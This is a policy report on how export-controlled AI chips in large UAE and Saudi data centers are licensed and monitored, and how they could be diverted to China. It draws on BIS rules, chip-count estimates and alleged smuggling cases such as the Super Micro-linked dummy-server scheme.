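# Security Monitoring of Large AI Compute Clusters in the Gulf States and the Risk of Chip Diversion

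## The Gulf's AI clusters and why their chips are controlled

Security monitoring of AI compute clusters means continually checking that export-controlled chips stay where their exporter declared them and that only permitted customers use them. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest AI data centers outside the United States and filling them with American chips that US law keeps from China. Monitoring is meant to guard against diversion, in which controlled chips, or the use of them, go to a person or place that the export authorization does not cover.

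### Chips, clusters and controls

An advanced AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models that is powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of those discussed in this report. US regulators score a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 2,000 × 8 = 16,000. One that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second also scores 16,000, because multiplying by bit length puts operations of different lengths on one scale.

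Training a large model means splitting the work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. A cluster is a set of chips, in one or more data centers, networked so that they can work together on such a task. The industry usually describes clusters by electrical power, in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW), which makes it hard to tell how many chips a cluster should contain. Sovereign compute is AI computing capacity that a state owns, sponsors or controls through a national company. The two main companies in the Gulf are G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

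The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. BIS justifies the restrictions on the grounds that the chips are dual-use. A chip that trains a translation model can also train a model for weapons design or mass surveillance, and inspecting the hardware doesn't reveal which. The controls therefore largely restrict who can receive a chip and where it can go. In 2023 BIS extended its license requirement to the Gulf states, partly out of concern that chips sold there would end up in China.

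### The buildout in late 2026

Far more AI computing capacity has been announced in the Gulf than has been installed. A headline figure may refer to announced capacity (a public plan), licensed chips (BIS has allowed the export), delivered chips (they are in the building) or running capacity (customers are using it). The security risks begin only when chips ship, because they can then go missing, and once they are running they can also serve the wrong customer.

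The biggest plan is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the US and UAE presidents unveiled in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus, several US companies will help operate it, and its computing is reserved for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The UAE also committed to measures against diversion, and the two governments promised stronger know-your-customer checks on who rents the machines. According to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the campus at full size could draw power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

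Very little of the planned campus has been built. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners for $30 billion. Its first 200 MW was due in 2026. In December, G42's data center subsidiary Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for those 200 MW and was entering commissioning, the testing stage before a site takes customers, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The two buildings account for 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity, and their computers were not yet in service. Khazna was also about to hand over a separate 100 MW data center in Ajman, another emirate, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

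The other 4 GW may never form a single campus. Iran fired missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors during the war that began in February 2026, damaging two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, cites six people who said Emirati officials were revising the plan. Four of them expected a network of sites across the country. Officials were also considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned. If the sources are right, whoever monitors the chips will have to cover more sites, some of them inside military-grade shelters.

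Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025. Humain has at least one advanced system in service, a cluster of AMD's MI355X chips that serves customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" (Gibson, 2026, *AMD-based AI system goes live in Saudia Arabia*). The announcement didn't give the cluster's size. AMD, Humain and the network company Cisco plan to add up to 250 MW more, starting in 2027.

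In October 2026, Humain announced a new deal with Nvidia for up to 84 MW of additional capacity, of which 50 MW would go to an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes two phases. The first is 14 MW of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 6,000 in total, with deployment planned to begin in the last quarter of 2026. The second is 70 MW of the newer Vera Rubin chips, about 21,000 in total, with target dates in mid-2027. The second phase includes the US customer's 50 MW and still depended on final agreements. Humain did not say whether the 84 MW adds to its earlier targets or counts toward them.

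Licenses cover far fewer chips than planned purchases. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, to G42 and Humain (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). It is unclear whether that limit applies to each company or to both combined. Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many. The license count has since become a poorer guide for the UAE, because a July 2026 rule lets approved organizations there buy advanced chips without a license.

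Behind Humain's running system stands a long queue of projects at earlier stages:

- At Oxagon on the Red Sea, Humain and its partner DataVolt have started building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus, as reported in MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
- A 100 MW site in Riyadh was out to tender in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).
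- A contractor has won early infrastructure work for a 6 GW campus, the subject of MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

Published figures for the overall target differ. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) gives 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, while *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) gives 3 GW by 2030. According to official Saudi data, the kingdom's entire data center capacity, AI and otherwise, was 467 MW in early 2026. Financing may be a better guide than targets. In November, a state lender signed two loans to Humain, one for grid connections that could support 1 GW and one for about 25 MW of chips.

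### How many chips a gigawatt holds

Builders state a site's size in power, so an outsider has to estimate how many chips it should contain. Humain's October figures of 84 MW and 27,000 chips imply roughly 3.1 kilowatts (kW) per chip, which presumably includes each chip's share of the power for other processors and networking.

The 3.1 kW per chip may or may not include cooling. If it does not, the estimate has to allow for overhead, usually by applying power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. Humain's state lender asks borrowers to aim for 1.4 or lower, according to Nexithon Technologies. At that ratio, a site drawing 1 GW in total has about 714 MW for computing, and 714,000 kW ÷ 3.1 kW is roughly 230,000 chips. If the 3.1 kW already covers cooling, or if "1 GW" refers to the computing equipment alone, the estimate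 rises to about 320,000.

The two chip generations in the deal give somewhat different results:

| Basis for the estimate | Power per chip | Chips in 1 GW, with 1.4 overhead | Chips in 1 GW, no added overhead | 3,000 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell phase (14 MW, 6,000 chips) | 2.3 kW | 310,000 | 430,000 | 0.7–1.0% |
| Whole expansion (84 MW, 27,000 chips) | 3.1 kW | 230,000 | 320,000 | 0.9–1.3% |
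| Vera Rubin phase (70 MW, 21,000 chips) | 3.3 kW | 210,000 | 300,000 | 1.0–1.4% |

The Blackwell row is the closest match for Stargate UAE, which is to use GB300 chips. The table's figures may be too low. In 2025, NVIDIA described Humain's original plan as several hundred thousand chips in up to 500 MW, which implies more chips per megawatt than any row in the table.

If 3,000 chips went missing from a 1 GW site using Nvidia's GB300, which is sold in racks of 72, the site would lose the equivalent of 42 of its more than 4,000 racks, or about 1 percent. The missing machines would have drawn 7 to 10 MW. The load of a gigawatt site probably varies by more than that in ordinary use, so metering its electricity would be a poor way to detect the loss. Whoever received the chips would still have enough for a sizable cluster, since 3,000 is half the number in Humain's whole Blackwell phase.

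By the same conversion, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi has room for about 60,000 to 86,000 Blackwell chips. The 35,000 that the United States authorized in November 2025 would not fill it, even if G42 received all of them.

### The motive, and what there is to lose

China has plenty of electricity and too few good chips. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, makes far fewer of them than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same energy. A Chinese developer who obtained Nvidia chips would probably have little trouble powering them.

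A few thousand diverted chips could matter a great deal to one company or military institute, even though they would not end a national shortage. Such a buyer might pay well above the list price, and that premium would tempt a middleman.

A Gulf cluster could lose three things, and each loss leaves different traces. One is the chips themselves. A stolen or resold chip is missing from its rack, so a careful count can reveal the loss. The recipient can use the chip for years.

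Restricted customers can also use the chips without moving them, through remote access over a network. Cloud companies sell such access as their ordinary business, and 20 MW of Humain's 84 MW is for its own cloud service. If a restricted customer rents time there under another firm's name, an inspector who counts racks won't detect it, because none are missing. The operator can cut the customer off once it finds out, but the customer keeps any models it has already trained.

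Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can also be stolen, and whoever copies them has the model. The Straits Times reported that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expects the finished Stargate UAE to be big enough to give all of the country's public bodies and businesses access to the leading AI models. If those models run in Abu Dhabi, their weights must be stored on machines there. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The owner still has the original, so may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall the copy. For a frontier developer, this could be the most expensive of the losses, even though no hardware goes missing.

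### What sets the Gulf apart

Any country that buys advanced chips could have some of them diverted. The Gulf's sites are unusually large, which makes a small diversion hard to detect, and the UAE is also one of the world's main re-export hubs. Goods routinely arrive at Dubai's ports and free zones, change hands and leave for other destinations, so a pallet of servers in transit attracts less notice there than it would in a country that imports mainly for its own use.

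Both states also do business with Washington and Beijing. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. The promise mattered because G42 had such ties in the past. Fortune (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, was among the firms openly discussing their use of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, in the same week that the Commerce Department approved chip exports to the kingdom. Aramco has since bought 49 percent of Humain. Running a Chinese model is legal and diverts no chips, but it means that a part-owner of a large stock of controlled chips has routine technical dealings with the country the controls target.

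Ownership is the most unusual feature. The Public Investment Fund holds the other 51 percent of Humain, and Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. An American official who wants to inspect a G42 site therefore needs the cooperation of a government in which the man who controls the company also runs security policy. State backing also means that both companies have a lot to lose. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst whom Hancock interviewed, thinks that both want to stay within the American AI ecosystem and are courting outside investors partly for that reason. G42 executives have held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to US companies. This gives the companies a real incentive to guard the chips and probably makes a deliberate, company-wide scheme unlikely, but the incentive is much weaker for a reseller,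 tenant or employee who could profit from a single sale.

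## Who may receive advanced chips in the Gulf, and on what conditions

Checking a Gulf data center for missing chips or forbidden customers requires knowing who may use it and which chips its owner may hold. For Saudi Arabia, that information starts with an export license, BIS's permission for a particular export. Since July 2026, exports to the UAE have often needed no license because BIS has approved the main recipients in advance. As a result, the US government can know a good deal about a chip when it reaches Riyadh but very little about the same chip when it reaches Abu Dhabi.

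### The individual license

The exporter, typically the chipmaker or a company that builds its chips into servers, applies to BIS before shipping and identifies the parties to the sale. BIS defines the purchaser as the person abroad who has agreed to buy the item for delivery to the ultimate consignee. The ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the item, and the end user is the person abroad that receives and ultimately uses it. Intermediate consignees, such as freight forwarders, handle the goods on the way. If Humain buys servers for its own data centers, it is the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user. If a Dubai distributor buys them on Humain's behalf, the exporter should also name the distributor in the application.

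The applicant also declares which chips it will ship, how many, what they cost and what the recipient will do with them. The form has a separate appendix for end users, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748*. BIS may also require supporting documents about the foreign parties and the goods' final destination, some issued by foreign governments and others signed by the purchaser or consignee. eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* requires a signed statement from the recipient for major defense equipment, but that category does not include commercial AI servers, so chip exports don't automatically require one.

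Under a 1995 executive order, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review any license application submitted to BIS, and more senior officials settle disagreements. BIS can refuse an application, approve it, or approve it with conditions, which the exporter must pass on to the other parties.

Those conditions can be specific. A January 2026 rule on chips for China (Federal Register, 2026) caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. It also requires the recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS can check the first condition against sales records. The second is harder to check, but an auditor can at least ask for the recipient's customer files.

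### The approvals for G42 and Humain

The approvals of November 19, 2025 probably cover the equivalent of up to 70,000 GB300s. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* sets the limit at "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, and *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that G42 and Humain could each buy that many. A Reuters report carried by Business Recorder valued 35,000 chips at about $1 billion, or roughly $29,000 each.

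The word "equivalent" suggests that a company may take other chip models instead, up to the same total, which complicates any later count. An inspector who finds 40,000 older chips in a hall would need a conversion rate to know whether the owner is over the limit, and the statement does not give one.

The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not describe them. BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements on the day of the announcement, so some of the detail was probably unsettled. The best public hint comes from the law firm Morgan Lewis. Its *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says that certain UAE companies have built compliance programs to meet the physical security, cybersecurity and diversion requirements that the US attached to earlier authorizations. It does not give the specific standards,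 so an outsider can't tell whether G42 must report each chip by serial number or only send BIS a total once a year.

### Two earlier schemes with published duties

The Biden administration tried twice to replace shipment-by-shipment licensing for data centers with something closer to accreditation.

The first attempt, in October 2024, extended BIS's validated end-user program to data centers. BIS would vet a data center once, and American exporters could then ship to it under a general authorization, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains. In return, the data center had to meet high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, accept on-site reviews by US officials, and report regularly to BIS.

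The far more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license for the most powerful chips almost everywhere, with exemptions for a small group of close allies. Most other countries, including the Gulf states, would each have had an allowance of about 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022. Data center companies could have earned larger allowances by reporting on their chips and meeting a security baseline that the US government uses for its own sensitive cloud systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also added controls on certain model weights.

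Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of BIS told enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). BIS never enforced the rule, but it remained in the regulations until BIS formally removed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies. In the meantime, BIS used part of the Diffusion Rule's text in the UAE.

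### The UAE rule of July 2026

BIS sorts countries into groups that largely determine which exports to them need a license. The UAE was in D:3, a group for countries of chemical and biological weapons concern, and D:4, the equivalent for missile technology. Effective July 10, 2026, the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* moved it to A:5, a favored group that consists mostly of close US allies. The UAE is an unusual member because it belongs to none of the four traditional international export control regimes (Squire Patton Boggs, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, 2026).

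BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies easing the controls by citing the UAE's support for US military operations and its commitment to preventing diversion. It adds that the UAE has reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

Changing the UAE's country group would by itself have ended the license requirement for chips, because BIS was enforcing it only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE in two ways. For the lower tier of advanced chips, it named the UAE in the regulation. For the top tier, which includes any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, it relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement and announced that it would enforce this for the UAE. The November rule has since rescinded the worldwide requirement and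 rewritten the section that contained it, so exporters of top-tier chips have to read the July text together with the November amendments.

BIS then made an exception that lets approved entities, the UAE recipients it has named, receive advanced chips without a license.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license? | Terms in the July rule |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
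| G42 (including G42 Cloud) and Core42 | Yes | Ends on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No end date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company focused on AI | No | BIS intends to review its license applications favorably |
| Any other company | No | May ask BIS for approval |

The government entry is the least specific. It names the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces and otherwise covers "government agencies" as a class. An exporter has to work out whether a buyer is an agency, which needs no license, or a state-owned corporation, which does. That could be difficult in Abu Dhabi, where the national security adviser also controls G42.

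The entry for G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 is the most likely to change soon. The two companies must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027 or apply again. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as April 10, but the date in the rule is April 6, 270 days after the rule took effect.

BIS did not define the phrase, so nobody outside the agency can say exactly what the companies have to do by then. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes it to mean moving their headquarters to the United States. Selling a controlling stake might also qualify, which would fit G42's preliminary talks about selling a majority stake. Even a completed sale might not be enough, because BIS mentions becoming a US company only in its explanation of the rule. Under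 a note in the regulation itself, the approval lapses on April 6 "absent subsequent notice by BIS", regardless of who owns G42 by then.

If the approval lapses, new deliveries to G42 and Core42 will need licenses again. The rule would not require the companies to give up chips they already have.

BIS made its promise to MGX in its explanation of the regulation but not in the regulation itself, so MGX still needs a license for each transaction, as Morgan Lewis notes.

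Other companies can apply to join the list by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS notifies the applicant within another five days. The Departments of Defense and Energy can review an ordinary license application but have no stated role in this decision, although it is a much larger one because it can allow any number of shipments.

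The required paperwork is also limited. According to Chan Robles' copy of the regulations, *15 C.F.R. Part 748*, a request about a particular end user must include the available information on the parties and the proposed use, along with model numbers and technical literature where these apply. BIS uses these requirements for all kinds of goods, and they do not include a security plan or a list of cloud customers, though officials could ask for more. BIS published no criteria for approving a company to receive chips. The July rule mentions an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record" as a factor only in its passage on Strategic Trade Authorization, a separate exception that covers military, space and other sensitive goods.

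### What an approved company must do in return

The rule does not cap volume. In November 2025 G42 could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, and eight months later it could buy as many as Nvidia would sell it. A cap may still exist under the 2025 agreement between the US and UAE governments. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* (2026) mentions a reported quota of 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth for G42. If that quota is real, it will not limit purchases for some time, because the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus can support at most about 86,000 Blackwell chips.

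The rule also sets no security standard for the buildings that will house the chips or for their networks, and it gives US officials no new right to enter the sites. BIS notes that it keeps an Export Control Officer in the UAE and works closely with local authorities, but one officer who depends on the host state's cooperation has limited capacity to monitor sites this large.

The rule does not require approved companies to report how many chips they hold or which ones. In November, BIS began requiring licenses for chips bound for five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, and it exempts American companies there only if the exporter reports the shipments. The eight American companies on the UAE list were approved without that condition.

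The rule does not tie the chips to a place either. The approved list has a column for addresses, but BIS entered "reserved" for both G42 and Core42. According to a note, the column is only there to help exporters identify the companies, which may take deliveries at any of their addresses in the UAE. Approved entities can also transfer chips to one another within the country without a license. An inspector who finds an empty rack in a Core42 building therefore has no BIS document showing that the chips should have been there.

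Approval does not override several older duties, including the controls on end uses and end users that apply worldwide. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), for example, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country needs a license for these chips wherever it is located. A Chinese cloud company's Dubai subsidiary would therefore still need a license.

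Exporters also remain liable if they know of a violation, and in export law knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the exception removes the license application but not the duty of due diligence. The firm also stresses that the United States can revise the arrangement quickly because it rests on administrative decisions. The threat of revision gives approved companies a strong reason to comply, provided that violations are detected.

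G42 and the American companies still have some security obligations. The agreement between the two governments includes commitments against diversion, and chips that G42 received under its 2025 license presumably remain subject to that license's conditions. Nvidia and the American cloud companies may also impose terms by contract. But these obligations are largely unpublished, and the July rule does not extend the 2025 license conditions to chips that arrive without a license. The UAE rule thus offers easier access while leaving any duties to private arrangements, whereas the validated end-user program and the Diffusion Rule would both have required published duties in exchange.

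BIS expected the rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year across all types of goods, and estimated that this would save $950 in paperwork. Each application would have contained names and quantities that officials could check later. Because a single application can cover thousands of chips, BIS may lose a lot of information even if the number of applications falls only slightly.

### Whether a cloud customer is an end user

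Chips can go to an approved company without a license only if the ultimate consignee and "all end users" are on the list. Egan and colleagues warn exporters to check every end user as well as the purchaser. Purchasers and freight forwarders do not need approval unless they also fill one of those two roles. A distributor that BIS has never vetted can therefore buy chips and deliver them to Core42 without a license.

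The phrase is harder to apply to Core42's own customers, because Core42 rents out computing. If everyone who rents a machine counts as an end user, Core42 could use its license-free chips to serve the UAE government, G42 and eight American companies, but renting a few servers to a Dubai bank for a week would bring back the license requirement. If renters do not count, BIS has approved Core42 and left it largely free to choose its customers.

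The second reading is probably right. An end user is someone who receives an item and uses it, and a cloud customer never receives the chip. BIS has also long held that cloud computing is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS also knew that Core42 was a cloud company when it approved the company, and an approval that excluded nearly all of its potential customers would have made little sense.

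Some of BIS's other statements suggest a broader view of who counts as an end user. In May 2025 it warned that exporters may need a license if they know that a customer will use the chips to train AI models for Chinese companies, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. According to Covington, approval under the UAE rule does not override that restriction. The new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies suggest a narrower view, since BIS would have had little need for them if such customers already counted as end users. However, Morrison Foerster reports that BIS makes "contestable assertions" in the same rule about the legal status of earlier rentals of this kind, so the agency may not accept that they were lawful.

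Whether a customer needs to be on the list also depends on its contract. A tenant who owns its servers and rents only floor space from Core42 needs to be on the list because it both receives and uses the chips. A customer who rents by the hour almost certainly does not. The requirement is less clear for a customer who leases whole racks for years and has sole control of them. BIS could argue that this customer has effectively received the chips, and it has published nothing that settles the question. OpenAI and Oracle avoid this problem at Stargate UAE because both are approved entities.

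On the narrower reading, the July rule does not give the US government a list of who is using the chips. The operator has that information, and its quality depends on how carefully the operator checks its customers.

### Saudi Arabia and the smaller Gulf states

None of this applies to Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* still places all five in Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and none in A:5, so exports of advanced chips to any of them need a license. The November rule did not change this requirement. None of the five has an equivalent of the UAE's list, so Saudi Arabia's Humain has no standing approval beyond what its licenses cover.

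The license requirement depends on the chips' destination, so it applies to American companies as well. Amazon can fill a data center in the UAE with advanced chips without a BIS license, but it needs one to send the same chips to Bahrain, where it also has data centers.

The gap may narrow if Washington grants similar treatment to other Gulf partners, in which case Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template. Squire Patton Boggs is more cautious and notes that the rule does not indicate whether BIS intends to repeat it. Extending the rule to Saudi Arabia on the same terms would remove the license file for Humain, which plans to buy several hundred thousand chips.

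### One shipment by both routes

Suppose a server maker sells 14 racks of GB300s, with 1,008 chips in all, for about $29 million and ships them from an American port. In one case the buyer is Core42 in Abu Dhabi, and in the other it is Humain in Riyadh, under a new license.

| Step | Core42, without a license | Humain, with a license |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | The exporter checks the approved list and looks for warning signs. The government learns nothing. | The exporter applies to BIS, which learns the parties, the chip model, the quantity, the value and the intended use. |
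| Review | None. BIS approved Core42 in July 2026. | BIS and other departments examine the sale and can attach conditions. |
| Departure | The exporter files an electronic record of the goods, their value and the ultimate consignee. | The exporter files the same record with a license number, which officials can match to the application. |
| Arrival and installation | The July rule requires no confirmation of delivery, address or serial numbers. | The government learns whatever the license conditions require. For the 2025 approval, these are unpublished. |
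| Resale inside the country | No license if the buyer is also approved, and no duty to tell BIS. | The sale needs a new license, so BIS should learn the new owner's name. |
| Rental to cloud customers | The July rule requires no customer list. | The license conditions may require one. |

If Humain's November 2025 approval covered the shipment, the sale would need no new review and would count 1,008 chips toward the approval's limit of 35,000. BIS could still match the racks to a recipient and a limit it had already examined.

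The export record at departure is the only document in the Core42 column that goes to the government, and it contains less information than a license. Shipping Solutions, a company that sells export software, explains that the filing system has no entry for the purchaser or the end user, whereas most licenses name both. Officials could add up Core42's filings to estimate how many chips it has received, but not to determine which building the chips went to or who was using them.

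Even that record exists only for goods that leave the United States. Contract manufacturers assemble many of Nvidia's racks in Taiwan, and a rack shipped directly from there to the Gulf generates no American export filing. The seller needs a US license to ship it to Humain, because American controls apply to these chips wherever they are made, so BIS has the application. The seller needs no license to ship it to Core42, so the US government may have no record of its own that the chips exist, and an inspector would have to get the starting count from the seller or Core42.

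## How chips can be diverted on the way to a data center or out of it

Once an inspector has a starting count from the seller, they have to follow each chip until someone destroys it. Several companies handle the chip along the way, each keeps its own records, and usually nobody is required to combine those records. In the main smuggling cases that American prosecutors have made public, the chips disappeared in the United States or Southeast Asia, not in the Gulf, before any declared data center had switched them on.

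### From order to disposal

Nvidia usually sells chips and circuit boards to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro Computer, which build the servers and sell them to cloud companies, sometimes through a distributor. A chip in Riyadh may have had three or four owners, and Nvidia may have dealt directly with only one of them.

| Stage | Main record | Who holds it | How custody can break |
|---|---|---|---|
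| Order | Purchase order, statement of the end user | Server maker, and BIS if the sale needs a license | The named end user is a front |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers of the servers and the chips inside | Server maker | An insider steers machines to a false customer |
| Freight | Air waybill, packing list, customs declarations | Forwarder, carrier, customs agencies | Someone repacks the goods or changes the destination |
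| Free-zone storage | Stock list | Warehouse company, zone authority | The goods change owners and leave for another country |
| Receipt at the site | Delivery note, asset register | Operator | The operator signs for boxes that nobody opens |
| Installation | Inventory that software reads from running machines | Operator | Staff later remove servers or chips |
| Spares and repairs | Stock ledger, return records | Operator, server maker, chipmaker | A chip leaves for repair and never comes back |
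| Resale | Sales contract, sometimes an export license | Old and new owners | The new owner is a front |
| Decommissioning | Certificate of destruction | Operator, recycler | The recycler sells working chips |

The first record matters most because everyone further down the chain relies on it. If the buyer lies about the end user, the invoice, packing list and customs declaration will all carry the same false name, so comparing them won't expose the lie. The server maker's list of serial numbers is more useful because the company draws it up before shipping the goods. Freight papers usually list boxes by number and weight, which isn't enough to show that a particular server arrived.

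In a free zone, traders can store, repack and re-export goods without paying import duty. A trader can also sell a pallet to another trader without moving it. Both practices are legal, but they make it harder to connect the goods to the name on the original order.

Servers can also sit in storage for months after delivery. They can't run until their hall has power, cooling and a network, and a builder who is late with any of these has to store them, possibly in a rented warehouse away from the site. Until a server is plugged in, the evidence that it exists is a labeled box. Such delays could easily happen in the Gulf. Khazna's first two buildings in Abu Dhabi were complete in December 2026 but not yet in service, and Humain plans to take in two generations of chips while several of its campuses are still under construction.

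Chips can also be diverted during repairs, in smaller numbers but steadily. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 54-day Meta training run on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times, and faults in the GPUs' memory interrupted it another 72 times. Those 220 faults amount to roughly 9 per 100 chips per year. At that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would have about 3,200 faults a year. Many need only a restart, but some chips will go to a repair depot, perhaps in another country, and a unit with a different serial number will come back. An auditor who counts only racks will not notice if nothing comes back.

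### Dummy servers in a rented warehouse

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send Nvidia-based servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the prosecutors' allegations in unusual detail, but no jury has tested them.

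Liaw and Chang allegedly had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, order servers as if for the firm's own use. False documents helped get the orders through the manufacturer's internal approval process. Many of the servers went from the United States to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

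Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Press accounts often treat that whole sum as smuggled. Prosecutors put a value on the diverted goods only for the period from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers went to China. If a server costs $30,000 to $50,000 for each chip in it, $510 million buys about 10,000 to 17,000 chips. (The low figure is close to the $29,000 per chip implied by the Gulf approvals of November 2025. The high one is a guess at what a complete server might cost.)

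In August 2025 the manufacturer audited a warehouse where Company-1 was supposedly keeping its purchases. According to prosecutors, the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of the servers already in China. Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same dummies for an end-use check by the Commerce Department, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter declared. Surveillance cameras recorded them moving labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas.

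An inspector who only counted boxes and compared the stickers with the manufacturer's list could have missed the dummy machines. Switching on a few machines picked at random would have exposed them.

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in April 2026, but Sun signed a plea agreement in September, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026). Liaw is awaiting trial and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and they describe its compliance staff as a target of the deception.

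### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud and data center company, bought Nvidia chips on a very large scale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies. According to a joint statement quoted in *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (EconoTimes, 2026), the Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024 after the department's monitoring raised concerns, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

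Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang later told senators that Nvidia stopped because the customer had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxed equipment at a data center, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). If that is right, an ordinary site visit revealed a problem that a year of official monitoring had left unsettled.

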